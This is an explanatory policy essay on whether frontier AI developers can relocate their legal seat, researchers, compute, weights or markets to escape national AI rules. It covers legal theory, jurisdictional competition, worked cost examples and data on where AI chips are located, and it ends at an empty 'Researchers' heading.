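# Regulatory arbitrage in frontier AI: can developers move to escape national rules?

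## What regulatory arbitrage means for AI developers

Regulatory arbitrage means choosing where or how to carry out an activity so that a lighter rule applies to it, without changing the activity much. Banks and multinational companies have done this for decades, often to lower their taxes or capital requirements. It is now an issue for frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time, because governments have begun to regulate such models and their rules differ. Developers sometimes warn that they will leave a state or country whose rules they dislike. Whether they could do so depends on which part of the company would move and what gives the government power over the company.

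### Arbitrage and its neighbours

*Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits* (Pollman, 2019) brings together legal scholars' slightly different definitions of regulatory arbitrage. Frank Partnoy, writing on financial derivatives, meant transactions intended to cut costs or make profits from differences between laws. Victor Fleischer's definition is based on a gap between the economic substance of a deal and its regulatory treatment. In his example, a company incorporates in Bermuda to save tax, although Delaware's corporate law would let it keep its managers in check most cheaply. The business is the same in either place, and Annelise Riles treats this sameness as the defining feature of arbitrage, in which "all relevant differences are differences of law or regulatory practice".

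Riles also separates jurisdictional arbitrage, which exploits a difference between two places, from categorical arbitrage, which exploits a difference between two legal labels. Warnings that developers will leave a state or country concern the jurisdictional kind. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) describes a categorical case. Chrysler designed a 2001 car to count as a light truck under American environmental rules, imported it as a passenger car to avoid a tax on trucks, and then removed the rear seats so that it counted as a truck again. AI developers have a similar opportunity, because several laws apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power (compute). Maldonado, in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, points out that a developer can derive a small model from a large one and keep much of its behaviour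 at a fraction of the cost, so two equally capable models can fall under different rules.

Evasion is breaking a rule and hoping not to get caught, as when a company smuggles export-controlled chips. Training a model in a country with no rule on training isn't evasion. Much conduct falls between these two cases, and the legal scholar Leo Katz coined the word "avoision" for it. Yew and her co-authors apply the word to the European Union's AI Act and set three conditions: the conduct complies with the letter of the law, it runs against the law's purpose, and the company gains from it. They concede that the Act is too new for much avoision to have been documented, so the tactics they list are predictions, which they support with precedents like Chrysler's.

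Regulatory arbitrage is hard to distinguish from an ordinary choice of site. A developer that builds a data centre somewhere for its cheap electricity is not engaging in regulatory arbitrage, even if the local rules are also light. The useful test is whether the company would have made the same choice if the rules were identical everywhere. Outsiders can seldom tell, because companies have several reasons for most moves and choose which ones to publicise.

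Leaving a market is also different from regulatory arbitrage, because the company gives up its activity there rather than continuing it without being subject to the rule. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, who study how companies respond to AI regulation, give the example of Google and Meta, which pulled out of China rather than comply with its censorship laws.

A threat to leave is easy to make and can change a law even if the company never moves. *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, describes relocation as a bargaining chip that companies have already tried to use against regulation. A company that threatens to leave and then stays may have been bluffing, or it may have got what it wanted, which makes the evidence harder to interpret.

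### The five parts of a developer

Talk of a company "moving" hides the fact that a frontier developer has at least five parts, which can sit in different places.

- The **legal seat** is the state or country of incorporation. Changing it, known as redomiciling, is largely paperwork and often moves no staff.
- The **headquarters and researchers** are the people who design, train and test the models, together with the executives who answer for them.
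- The **training compute** is the set of data centres where the training runs take place. The developer may own them or rent them.
- The **model weights** are the numerical parameters that training produces. They amount to a large file, and anyone who has the file and enough chips can run the model.
- The **customers** use the model over the internet or inside other companies' products. A developer cannot move them, but it can choose which countries to serve.

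A company can sometimes rearrange these parts on paper alone. Shortly before Europe's data-protection regulation took effect in 2018, Facebook rewrote its terms to make its American headquarters, instead of its Irish office, responsible for the data of 1.5 billion users. Those users stayed where they were and kept using the same service. According to Pollman, Facebook had originally run their accounts from Ireland to benefit from low corporate tax, but this had also exposed it to European privacy law.

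### Three grounds for reaching a developer

A government can regulate a developer on three grounds. A *location rule* applies because an activity, such as training a model, takes place in the regulator's territory. A *market-access rule* applies because somebody sells or uses the product there, wherever the developer made it. *Home-state control* is a government's power over a company whose people, assets, technology or legal seat are in its territory, including the power to stop exports.

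| Part of the developer | Location rule | Market-access rule | Home-state control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal seat | No | No | Yes: company law, and authority over the corporation itself |
| Headquarters and researchers | Yes: employment law, and rules on development work in that place | No | Yes: limits on taking technical knowledge abroad |
| Training compute | Yes: rules on training runs, data centres and copying | Indirectly, where conditions of sale cover how the developer trained the model | Yes, where the chips need an export licence |
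| Model weights | Yes: rules on the servers that hold them | Once the developer offers the model | Yes, if the government treats weights as controlled technology |
| Customers | No | Yes | Yes, if the government bars sales to foreigners |

Governments use market-access rules partly because companies can escape rules tied to location. *AI regulation*, the academic article behind Lancieri and his co-authors' model, describes a sequence of moves. A government regulates what companies do on its territory, and the companies either adapt their products or escape through arbitrage. The government then either tolerates the escape or switches to a cross-border rule, which covers conduct anywhere that has effects at home. A company that still finds the rule too costly has to leave the market.

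Moving abroad does not by itself free a developer from the EU's AI Act. According to Yew and colleagues, the Act covers foreign providers that place an AI system on the EU market or put it into service there, or whose system produces output for use in the Union. The purpose, stated in Recital 22 of the Act's explanatory preamble, is to prevent circumvention. Providers from outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it. When a market is large enough, companies may follow its rules everywhere to avoid building separate versions, which is known as the Brussels effect.

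Home-state control works through a different set of laws. Redwood Research lists the main American ones. Advanced AI chips fall under the Export Administration Regulations, and physically taking controlled chips out of the country counts as an export even if the company sells them to nobody. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president freeze assets and block transactions with a foreign element once he finds an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. Neither power needs a new vote in Congress. The government has also used export control on models themselves: on 12 June 2026, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* records, it issued a directive blocking access by non-US citizens to Mythos and Fable, two models from the American developer Anthropic. (CSIS is the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.)

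### A company in four places

Suppose a company called Larkfield is incorporated in Delaware, employs researchers in California, trains its models in the United Arab Emirates and sells them in Germany. Its managers resent the rules in all four places and decide to move one part of the business at a time.

The charter is the easiest part of a company to move. Moving Larkfield's to Nevada changes the law that governs its directors and shareholders. It doesn't change the company's duties in the Emirates or Germany, and California can still regulate the offices there and the people who work in them. Federal authority over the company is also unchanged. Even a charter in Bermuda would leave the staff, bank accounts and know-how in the United States.

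Larkfield's managers next move the researchers to Texas. California's workplace law no longer applies to them, but the state's frontier-AI law, SB 53, may still apply to the company. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* contrasts that law with New York's RAISE Act, which covers only models developed or operated at least partly in New York. SB 53's text has no such limit. If the managers had chosen Toronto instead, they would also have had to consider American export law, because sharing controlled technical knowledge with a foreign office can be an export.

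Rules on training are easier to escape. If the Emirates began to require safety tests before every large training run, Larkfield could avoid the requirement by renting data centres in another country for its next model. Its German customers would notice no difference. However, EU law would still govern the sale of the finished model, and Larkfield would need the US government's permission to ship its American chips to the new site.

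Fourth, Larkfield copies its model weights to Singapore and serves its German customers from there instead of from Frankfurt. Any German rules about the servers no longer apply, but the AI Act still does, because people in Germany use the output. Yew and colleagues suggest that a company might try to get round the Act by running the model outside the EU, passing its output to an employee who is also outside, and letting only that employee's decision reach European users. The company could then argue that nobody in the EU uses an AI system's output. That argument might well fail, because Recital 22 extends the Act to output "intended to be used in the Union".

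Larkfield could escape the AI Act by no longer selling to customers in Germany or anywhere else in the EU, but it would lose the revenue from them, so this would be a withdrawal from the market rather than regulatory arbitrage. To escape the American government's control, it would have to move its people, money, chips and model weights out of the country more or less together, and the government could forbid the move.

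Larkfield is hypothetical, so it can move more easily than a real company could. Pollman asks why real companies do not practise more arbitrage, given how many differences between laws they could exploit. Much of her answer is that a company cannot pick one statute from a foreign legal system and leave the rest. It also has to consider where it can find investors and skilled staff, and where its executives want to live. She adds that a company can lose public approval if it pursues arbitrage aggressively. In her account, arbitrage is most attractive where a company can choose a single law in isolation. Of the things a frontier developer might move, its corporate charter fits that condition best and its researchers fit it least.

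### The rules in late 2026

The EU has the broadest rules. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training passes 10²⁵ operations, although the developer can rebut the presumption, and CSIS finds that EU rules cover more models and more kinds of harm than any American state law. California, New York and Illinois set their threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations, and keep their strictest duties for developers with revenue above $500 million. Their laws centre on published safety frameworks and incident reports, and Illinois also requires outside evaluation. Congress has passed no frontier-AI law, but Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, count three serious bills as of 4 December, each of which would let the government block dangerous models. For now the White House relies on agreements with companies. Cameron (2026),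 in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, reports that a June order asks developers to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release. Six companies signed an accord in September that Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as voluntary, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that they are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. The arrangement may be less voluntary than it sounds, because Hashim and colleagues say that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise what the administration already does. China keeps strict control over training data and foreign AI systems. The Gulf states have so far relied mainly on national strategies, ethics guidelines and data-protection law.

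### Why it matters for catastrophic risk

New York's definition of catastrophic risk, which closely follows California's, includes a model contributing to the death or serious injury of 50 or more people, or to at least $1 billion in damage. It also lists expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and models that escape their developer's control. Harm on that scale would not stop at a border. A state with strict rules gains little protection if the same company can train the same model elsewhere, which is one reason why *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* (Dennis et al., 2024) counts both regulatory arbitrage and cross-border harm among the factors that favour international rules. In *The AI Governance Arbitrage*, a United Nations University article, Tshilidzi Marwala fears that avoiding safety rules could become a competitive advantage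 and set off a race to the bottom in which jurisdictions lower their standards, but he names no developer that has moved for this reason.

Some of the danger may also arise before there are any customers. Developers use new models inside the company before releasing them, or without releasing them at all. A rule that applies only when a model goes on sale doesn't cover this internal deployment. New York requires large developers to address catastrophic risk from internal use in their published safety frameworks. The SAFE AI Act, one of the three bills in Congress, would have government evaluators test models before internal deployment as well as before release. A government can make such duties a condition of selling the company's other models. Otherwise it has to rely on home-state control or on a location rule, and a developer can escape a location rule by moving the work.

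## When competition between jurisdictions lowers standards

A government that fears losing a developer has a reason to weaken its rules. If it does, rival governments have a reason to weaken theirs, and a race to the bottom starts. Economists and lawyers have studied this kind of competition for decades in local taxation, company law and pollution control. Their models make opposite predictions about whether standards fall, because they make different assumptions about what companies can move and who is harmed by weak rules.

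### Towns and their residents

The oldest of these models, from Tiebout's *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* (1956), is optimistic. If a government taxes people according to how much they value a service, they have a reason to understate that value, since they can use the service anyway. Tiebout argued that people reveal what they want by choosing where to live. A family that cares about schools moves to a suburb that spends heavily on them and pays the taxes that go with it. If enough towns offer different combinations of services and taxes, most residents get something close to what they would have bought in a market.

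Tiebout openly made many assumptions. He assumed that there are many towns, that households know what each one offers, and that they can move freely because they live on dividends and don't depend on local jobs. He also assumed that no town's services help or harm its neighbours, and that each town has an ideal size, which depends on some fixed resource such as the length of its beach. Towns below that size recruit newcomers. Bewley (1981), in *A Critique of Tiebout's Theory of Local Public Expenditures*, worked out a rigorous version of the theory and found that it holds only under very special assumptions, which make local public goods essentially private. Under more general assumptions, the towns may never settle into a stable pattern, or may settle into one that wastes resources.

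For AI, the assumption that a jurisdiction's choices don't affect its neighbours causes the most trouble. A town that neglects its library harms its own residents, but a state that lets a developer train a dangerous model gains the taxes and wages while sharing the danger with everyone else. Even if companies had full information and could choose among hundreds of states, such a state would tend to set a lower standard than everyone affected would choose together.

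### Delaware and its shareholders

American company law comes closer to Tiebout's model, because a company can cheaply change the state whose law governs its managers and shareholders. Most of the largest listed companies have chosen Delaware. According to *The Market for Corporate Law Redux* (Romano, 2014), incorporations supplied an average of 17% of the state's tax revenue between 1966 and 2000, and the share has been 20% or more since 1992.

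William Cary argued in 1974 that Delaware had won these companies by pleasing their managers at the shareholders' expense, and he called the result a "race for the bottom". Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that companies do shop for law and states do compete for their fees, but he thought Cary had left out the investors. He argued that if a state's law lets managers enrich themselves, investors pay less for shares of companies incorporated there, which makes it more expensive for those companies to raise capital. Some fail, and others are taken over by hostile bidders who replace the managers. Managers who want to keep their jobs should therefore choose law that shareholders like, which would push states to raise their standards.

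Romano mostly sides with Winter. She reads the data as showing that competition has tended to produce company law that investors prefer. Other scholars doubt that there is much of a race. Marcel Kahan and Ehud Kamar pointed out that officials outside Delaware show little interest in attracting companies. Romano answers that most states compete defensively, revising their company law to stop local firms from leaving for Delaware. Roe (2003), in *Delaware's Competition*, sees the federal government as Delaware's main competitor because it takes over, or threatens to take over, issues that are big enough. Ahdieh (2009), in *Trapped in a Metaphor*, separates competition among managers from competition among states, and argues that competition among states does not push shareholder protection up or down. The debate has continued for half a century, and some well-known companies have recently left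 Delaware.

Even if Winter is right about company law, his argument doesn't apply to AI safety. His argument works because the shareholders who would suffer from bad law also set the share price. Romano relies on the same condition when she says corporate law has no significant spillovers. Most people an AI model might injure own no shares in its developer. Their losses affect the developer's cost of capital only if investors expect courts to make it pay.

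### Taxes, pollution and mobile capital

Models of tax competition show how two governments can enter a race to the bottom that both would prefer to avoid. Suppose two states each host $100 billion of taxable investment and tax it at 20%, so each collects $20 billion. One cuts its rate to 15% and draws $50 billion of investment from the other. It now collects $22.5 billion, and its neighbour collects $10 billion. The neighbour can raise its revenue to $15 billion by matching the cut and winning its investment back. If it does, each state has the same investment as at the start but collects $5 billion less.

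The race starts only if enough capital moves. If the first cut had attracted just $10 billion, the state that made it would have collected $16.5 billion, less than before the cut. With these numbers, the cut raises revenue only if more than a third of the neighbour's investment moves.

Companies appear to have moved less than the pessimistic models predict. The legal scholar Anu Bradford reviews the debate in *Exporting Standards* (2014) and finds no large-scale movement of businesses to pollution havens or of capital away from high corporate taxes, although some examples of a race to the bottom remain. She notes that France taxed corporate profits at 34% while Ireland, in the same European market, taxed them at 12.5%. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato surveyed the research on environmental rules and concluded that the effects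 on competitiveness are generally small. Neither Bradford nor Abiri gives an effect size, so their accounts support a small average effect but cannot show how much business a given cost increase would cause to move.

That average is weak evidence about AI. A company can shift profits on paper while its factories and staff stay where they are, so a count of relocations misses some of the arbitrage. A government may also have kept a tax or standard low to prevent departures, in which case competition has affected policy even though no company leaves. And if most environmental rules cost a factory less than moving would, few factories would move, whatever their owners thought of the rules.

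### How strict rules spread

Competition can also push standards up. California has a large market and a preference for strict consumer and environmental rules. Manufacturers that want to sell there have to meet its standards, and many find it cheaper to build all their products the same way. The political scientist David Vogel described this as the California effect. Bradford built her account of the Brussels effect on it and set out five conditions:

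1. The market is so large that companies can't easily replace the sales they would lose by leaving it.
2. The regulator has the expertise to write rules and the power to punish companies that break them.
3. The regulator prefers stricter rules than other governments do.
4. The rule applies to something that cannot easily move. Consumers mostly stay where they are, but capital does not.
5. Producing to one standard everywhere is cheaper than keeping separate versions, or separate versions are impossible.

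Cars illustrate the first condition. The EU's rules on recycling old vehicles had little effect on American carmakers, which sold almost no cars in Europe, but Korean and Japanese manufacturers with large European sales adapted to the rules.

According to Bradford, earlier scholars thought the California effect applied to rules on products but largely not to rules on production. She believes they underestimated the effect, but the distinction matters for AI because a rule on how developers train models is a rule on production. Such a rule can spread through trade only if a government makes it a condition of selling the finished model.

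In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) applied the theory to the EU's AI Act while it was still a proposal. In their account, a company first decides whether to stay in the European market and, if it stays, whether to sell the EU-compliant version elsewhere too. Selling one version everywhere saves the cost of developing and maintaining a second, but that version may be more expensive to run or less attractive to customers outside Europe. The EU's rule spreads when the saving exceeds these losses.

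Their five factors are adapted from Bradford's. Besides the size of the market, they consider whether a few multinational companies dominate it, since a company that sells in only one region doesn't spread that region's rules abroad. They replace Bradford's fifth condition with a comparison of what it costs to offer one version of a product and what it costs to offer several. They put Europe's share of the world AI market at 15% or more, after comparing estimates based on AI spending (about 20%), software sales (22%) and economic output (15%).

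A second version of a model costs more the earlier in development it has to separate from the first. A developer can show only European customers a notice that they are talking to a machine, so Siegmann and Anderljung expected such duties to spread only weakly beyond Europe. But if a rule changes a model's initial training on large amounts of data, making a second version would mean repeating that training. Siegmann and Anderljung thought EU rules for some general-purpose models were likely to spread, depending partly on whether the law required such early changes.

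By contrast, Brookings' *The limited global impact of the EU AI Act* summarises a report that predicted only a limited Brussels effect, and Almada and Radu (2024) argue in *The Brussels Side-Effect* that the Act could even reduce the global reach of EU policy. *Is there still a Brussels effect for artificial intelligence* (2025) finds the effect less apparent for AI than it was for online shopping and social media. Developers have also withheld some products from Europe, as Siegmann and Anderljung's first step allows for when the market is not worth the cost.

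### When a company stays and when it leaves

The same cost can drive a company away under one kind of rule but not under another, and a calculation shows why. Suppose Larkfield, the hypothetical developer, earns $10 billion a year in profit, $2 billion of it from customers in jurisdiction A. It trains its models in A, and moving that work elsewhere would cost the equivalent of $0.5 billion a year. A is considering a rule that would cost Larkfield $0.1 billion, $1 billion or $3 billion a year, depending on how strict it is.

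If A adopts a location rule, Larkfield can move its training and keep selling to customers in A. It leaves when the rule costs more than the $0.5 billion a year it would spend on moving. If A adopts a market-access rule, the rule applies to any model on sale in A, wherever it was trained, so Larkfield can avoid it only by giving up its customers there. It then leaves when the rule costs more than $2 billion a year. The table compares Larkfield's annual profit under each choice.

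| Yearly cost of the rule | Location rule | Market-access rule |
|---|---|---|
| $0.1 billion | Stays: $9.9 billion, against $9.5 billion if it moves | Stays: $9.9 billion, against $8 billion if it withdraws |
| $1 billion | Moves: $9.5 billion, against $9 billion if it stays | Stays: $9 billion, against $8 billion if it withdraws |
| $3 billion | Moves: $9.5 billion, against $7 billion if it stays | Withdraws: $8 billion, against $7 billion if it stays |

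Larkfield would leave A over the $1 billion rule only if A applied it as a location rule. The threat to leave would then be credible, and A could keep the training site only by cutting the rule's cost to $0.5 billion or less. Under a market-access rule, Larkfield would lose $1 billion a year by leaving, so A can treat the threat as a bluff.

Under the location form of the $3 billion rule, Larkfield moves its training out of A, but A's residents can still buy the model. Under the market-access form, Larkfield stops selling the model in A and has no reason to move its training.

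Governments can change the cost of moving. If American export controls raised it to $4 billion a year, Larkfield would stay even under the $3 billion location rule. If another country offered Larkfield a subsidy of $0.45 billion a year to move there, the net cost would fall to $0.05 billion, and the $0.1 billion location rule would be enough to drive it out. Market size also matters, because a place that supplied only $0.2 billion of Larkfield's profit would lose the company's products if it imposed the $1 billion market-access rule.

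Larkfield may obey a market-access rule in A without following it elsewhere. Suppose a separate version for the rest of the world would cost $0.3 billion a year to develop and maintain, while selling the compliant version there would cost $0.2 billion a year in lost sales and extra running costs. Larkfield would then sell the compliant version everywhere. If selling the compliant version abroad cost $0.4 billion instead, Larkfield would keep two versions, and A's rule would protect only A's residents.

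### Why cheap laws are a poor test

Suppose a disclosure law like California's cost Larkfield $10 million a year, a fiftieth of the cost of moving. The company would stay whether A's law was a location rule or a market-access rule, so its decision to stay would provide almost no evidence of what it would do under a stricter law.

A delay could cost far more. Suppose A required Larkfield to wait three months before training each year's new model and, as an extreme case, the company lost a quarter of its annual profit as a result. As a location rule, this would cost Larkfield $2.5 billion a year, because it would hold back sales to customers all over the world. Larkfield would pay $0.5 billion to escape it.

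A could instead delay only the model's release to its own residents. Larkfield would then lose a quarter of the $2 billion it earns in A, or $0.5 billion, and would stay in the market. But that delay would not cover training or internal deployment. To cover them, A could refuse entry to any model whose developer had not waited three months before training it, wherever the training took place. The wait would again cost Larkfield $2.5 billion, more than its whole profit in A, so it would withdraw.

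The loss might be smaller, because customers would keep paying for the older model, or larger, if a rival used the three months to win them over. The evidence from disclosure laws, like the small average effects of environmental rules, may not apply to a law that delays or forbids training, which could be the first kind to cost a developer more than moving would.

### Trading arbitrage against fragmentation

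A government that replaces its location rules with market-access rules makes arbitrage harder, but if many governments do so, a developer may have to satisfy dozens of different laws at once. According to *AI regulation*, governments and companies have to balance the risk of arbitrage against the risk of fragmentation, in which incompatible rules split the world into separate markets.

Lancieri and colleagues describe four ways the competition could end. In the first, each country regulates at home and accepts some evasion. Companies can still operate across borders, and the arrangement works well as long as compliance is cheap. The second is harmonisation through treaties, mutual recognition or coordinated rule-making. Competition authorities took this route with merger review because one country's veto could block a large international deal. In the third, a single powerful jurisdiction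 sets the standard for everyone, as the EU did when it required USB-C chargers and Apple adopted them worldwide. The fourth is fragmentation, in which countries insist on their own rules whatever the cost, and companies have to build separate products or abandon markets.

Companies have the most room for arbitrage when governments knowingly tolerate it. Harmonisation removes the legal differences they exploit, at least among the countries that take part, but it doesn't guarantee strict rules. Lancieri and colleagues think the real danger is that corporate lobbying will lead countries to harmonise at a low standard.

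They expect what they call strategic fragmentation. Governments will insist on their own rules for computing infrastructure and training data, where they care most about control, and allies will cooperate where they benefit from it. They point to an American executive order of January 2025 that cancelled several safety measures. Companies might read it as an invitation to move to the United States.

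Different laws do not always require different models. A developer can often publish an extra report, add a label or filter some outputs in one country while using the same trained model everywhere. As Siegmann and Anderljung's point about early changes suggests, the costs become serious when governments make conflicting demands about training itself. This argument is convincing for most frontier-AI laws now in force. It would fail if one large market banned a training method that another required, or if several governments each claimed the right to approve a training run.

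American policy has also moved towards stricter oversight since the forecast, as the White House's June order and the bills in Congress show. A government that is worried enough can evidently do this even while competing for investment.

### Deregulating to win a race

Governments may also lower their standards because they fear falling behind another country, even when no company threatens to leave. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice", in which a government accepts weaker safeguards now to win the race and plans to regulate afterwards. His examples from outside the United States include China and Britain. China dropped a general licensing requirement from the final text of its 2023 rules on generative AI, although it kept security assessments and strict controls on content. Britain delayed a comprehensive AI bill amid worries about scaring off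 investment. These cases are some of the more direct evidence that competition softens AI rules, but Abiri acknowledges that outsiders have to infer Beijing's motives from public statements and successive drafts.

He argues that the sacrifice makes sense only under three assumptions, all of which he rejects: that a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, that regulation slows developers enough to matter, and that being first adds more to a country's security than hasty deployment takes away.

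On the first, he cites Stanford's AI Index, which tracked the scores of American and Chinese models on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking. The best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, although the United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure. Chinese developers have not closed the gap since then, and in late 2026 their best open models are some months behind the American frontier, but Abiri's argument assumes a lead of months.

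His case on the second is weaker. He gives examples of regulation that helped companies, such as the British financial regulator's "sandbox", which lets firms test new products under supervision. Firms that successfully completed their tests attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers. But successful firms would probably have attracted more investment anyway, so the scheme may explain only part of the difference. Abiri also concedes that badly designed rules slow companies down. For example, the Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the 2008 financial crisis, raised American banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year.

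Another of Abiri's examples can also support his opponents. The American drug regulator's median review time for new medicines fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 months after Congress reformed the process. Abiri takes this as proof that clear procedures can speed up an industry, but an AI developer whose lead lasts only months could still lose it during a ten-month review. He also reports that Chinese regulators held back Baidu's chatbot for about six months while they assessed its security.

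The best reply to Abiri is that a single government cannot stop the race by holding back, even though everyone would be safer if nobody raced. In the tax example, both states would have been better off at 20%, but the one that kept its rate there while the other cut ended up with the least revenue. Abiri's conclusion holds for a country acting alone only if deregulation harms that country even when its rivals keep racing.

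His third claim therefore matters most. If a lead of a few months brings little security and careless deployment brings serious danger, a country gains from keeping its safeguards whatever its rivals do. If a short lead could be decisive, for instance because AI was speeding up the next round of AI research, the reply is stronger, and a government would have reason to keep a safeguard that slowed its developers only if its main rivals accepted a similar one.

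## Where frontier AI is built and what it would take to move it

In the Larkfield calculation, the company's decision depended on the cost of moving its training, for which we used an invented figure of $0.5 billion a year. A real developer's cost depends on its chips, electricity supply, researchers and money, which take anywhere from minutes to years to move.

### Where the chips are

Most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States. Epoch AI, a research group, keeps a database of large clusters of GPUs, the chips that do most AI work. In May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of these clusters' combined performance and China had 15%. The database relies mainly on company announcements and press reports, so it misses unpublicised clusters. The Federal Reserve (2026), which uses the same data, treats the Chinese figures as a lower bound.

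A newer method uses Taiwan's export records to track advanced AI chips, almost all of which pass through there for packaging. According to the results in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, published in October 2026, 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the release, adds that the American share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the chips by number, but they are weaker on average.

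Customs records can miss smuggled chips, which matter most for China. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's compute. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. The estimate could be off by a factor of two in either direction, but it shows that chips can be moved across borders even when the law forbids it.

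AI compute is much more concentrated than data centres in general. According to S&P Global, the United States has 39% of the power available to computing equipment across all data centres, and China has 22%. Europe has many data centres but few AI chips. In *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) put the European Union's share of high-performance AI compute below 5%. They add that all of Europe's publicly reported major AI data centres together appear to have less AI compute than one campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Amazon runs for Anthropic.

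Within the United States, most of the chips are far from the states that have passed frontier-AI laws. Epoch AI tracks 99 large AI sites through satellite images and permits. The states with the most sites are Texas (15), Ohio and Virginia (7 each), and Nebraska and Iowa (4 each). The largest site is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, with 1,246 megawatts of computing equipment and about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. The survey started with American sites and is still expanding abroad, so it is a better guide to where compute is within the country than to the American share of the world total. A Californian developer that trains in Texas has already separated its researchers from its compute, probably for land and power, and California's SB 53 may still apply to it.

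### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. The count covers chips from the main designers, including Huawei, and converts them to H100-equivalents by peak speed, which can differ from speed on real work.

A company can keep its chips outside its home country. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, separate the country where a company has its headquarters from the country where it operates. Swiss companies hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, but operations in Switzerland account for only one. Vietnamese companies hold one position, while operations in Vietnam account for four. They warn that neither headquarters nor operations alone give a government control. A developer that moves a training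 run from an Amazon data centre in Ohio to one abroad may escape an American rule based on location, but its supplier is still an American company.

The companies that train frontier models are often tenants. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five of them used in December 2025:

| Developer | H100-equivalents (median) | 90% range | Main source of chips |
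|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Rented from cloud companies |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Owned by its parent |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Rented from cloud companies |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Owned by its parent |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Owned |

OpenAI and Anthropic could leave a country without selling a data centre, but they would need to rent enough chips elsewhere. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts total chip sales by the end of 2025 at roughly 20 million H100-equivalents. If 18% of these were outside the United States and China, as the customs estimate implies, that was about 3.6 million, many of them already in use by other customers. OpenAI alone would have needed almost half of that 3.6 million.

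A developer would need less computing capacity abroad if it moved only part of its work. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split about equally between research and training and serving customers. In 2024, most of the research and training compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. A location rule that covered only the final run would therefore be much easier to escape than one that covered all development, because the developer could leave its experiments where they were.

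### What a new site costs

The largest AI sites now use a gigawatt of electricity, enough to supply about a million American homes. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) puts the typical cost at $44 billion for each gigawatt that reaches the servers, with $30 billion going to computing hardware and the rest to items such as buildings, cooling, electrical equipment and land. The American sites in the survey take between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach a gigawatt of total power. Some of those dates are forecasts, and construction is counted from when builders clear the land, so the figures exclude the time spent finding a site.

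Cheap electricity is a fairly weak reason to move because power is a small share of a data center's costs. In Epoch AI's model, a one-gigawatt American site costs $8.5 billion a year to own and run, with the cost of hardware spread over its working life. The modeled site uses about 7.1 billion kilowatt-hours a year at 8.34 cents each, so electricity costs $0.6 billion, or 7% of the total. A small rise in chip prices could outweigh the savings from even free electricity.

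Delay can reduce a data centre's value more than higher electricity prices or the loss of tax breaks. Phillips-Robins and his co-authors modelled a 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries over a twelve-year life. In the United States it would be worth about $10 billion. That value would fall by $543 million if the data centre opened a year late, $441 million if the price of electricity doubled, and $338 million if the project lost the usual state tax breaks. They estimate that getting from approval to running chips takes about 22 months in the United Arab Emirates, before any delay from the war in Iran, and 24 months in the United States. Most of the other countries need two to three years, and Germany needs the longest. The researchers are more confident in the overall pattern than in the exact figures, because much of the relevant data is private.

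Their model suggests that a developer with a half-built American site would wait out a three-month hold for a new review rather than move. The hold would cost it $178 million, while starting again abroad might set it back 18 months, at a cost of $877 million. A company choosing its next site has nothing to abandon, so delays could more easily send it abroad. If American projects took a year longer, the United States would fall to fifth in the ranking, behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India.

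Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) reports that some American counties have already stopped new data centres and that several state legislatures are considering statewide moratoriums. Power plants are another bottleneck. IFP, a Washington think tank, notes that the largest maker of gas turbines has reportedly sold its output beyond 2030. Moving abroad wouldn't avoid this shortage, since foreign buyers are in the same queue.

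The world's stock of AI chips roughly tripled in 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, so choices about new sites can quickly change where most of the chips are. If the stock tripled again and every new chip went abroad, the American share would drop from 75% to 25% in a year without any American data centre closing. Nothing like this is happening. The United States took a larger share of new chips in early 2026 than its average since 2022. But if a government's rules drove away new construction, today's concentration of chips would not protect it for long.

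### Researchers

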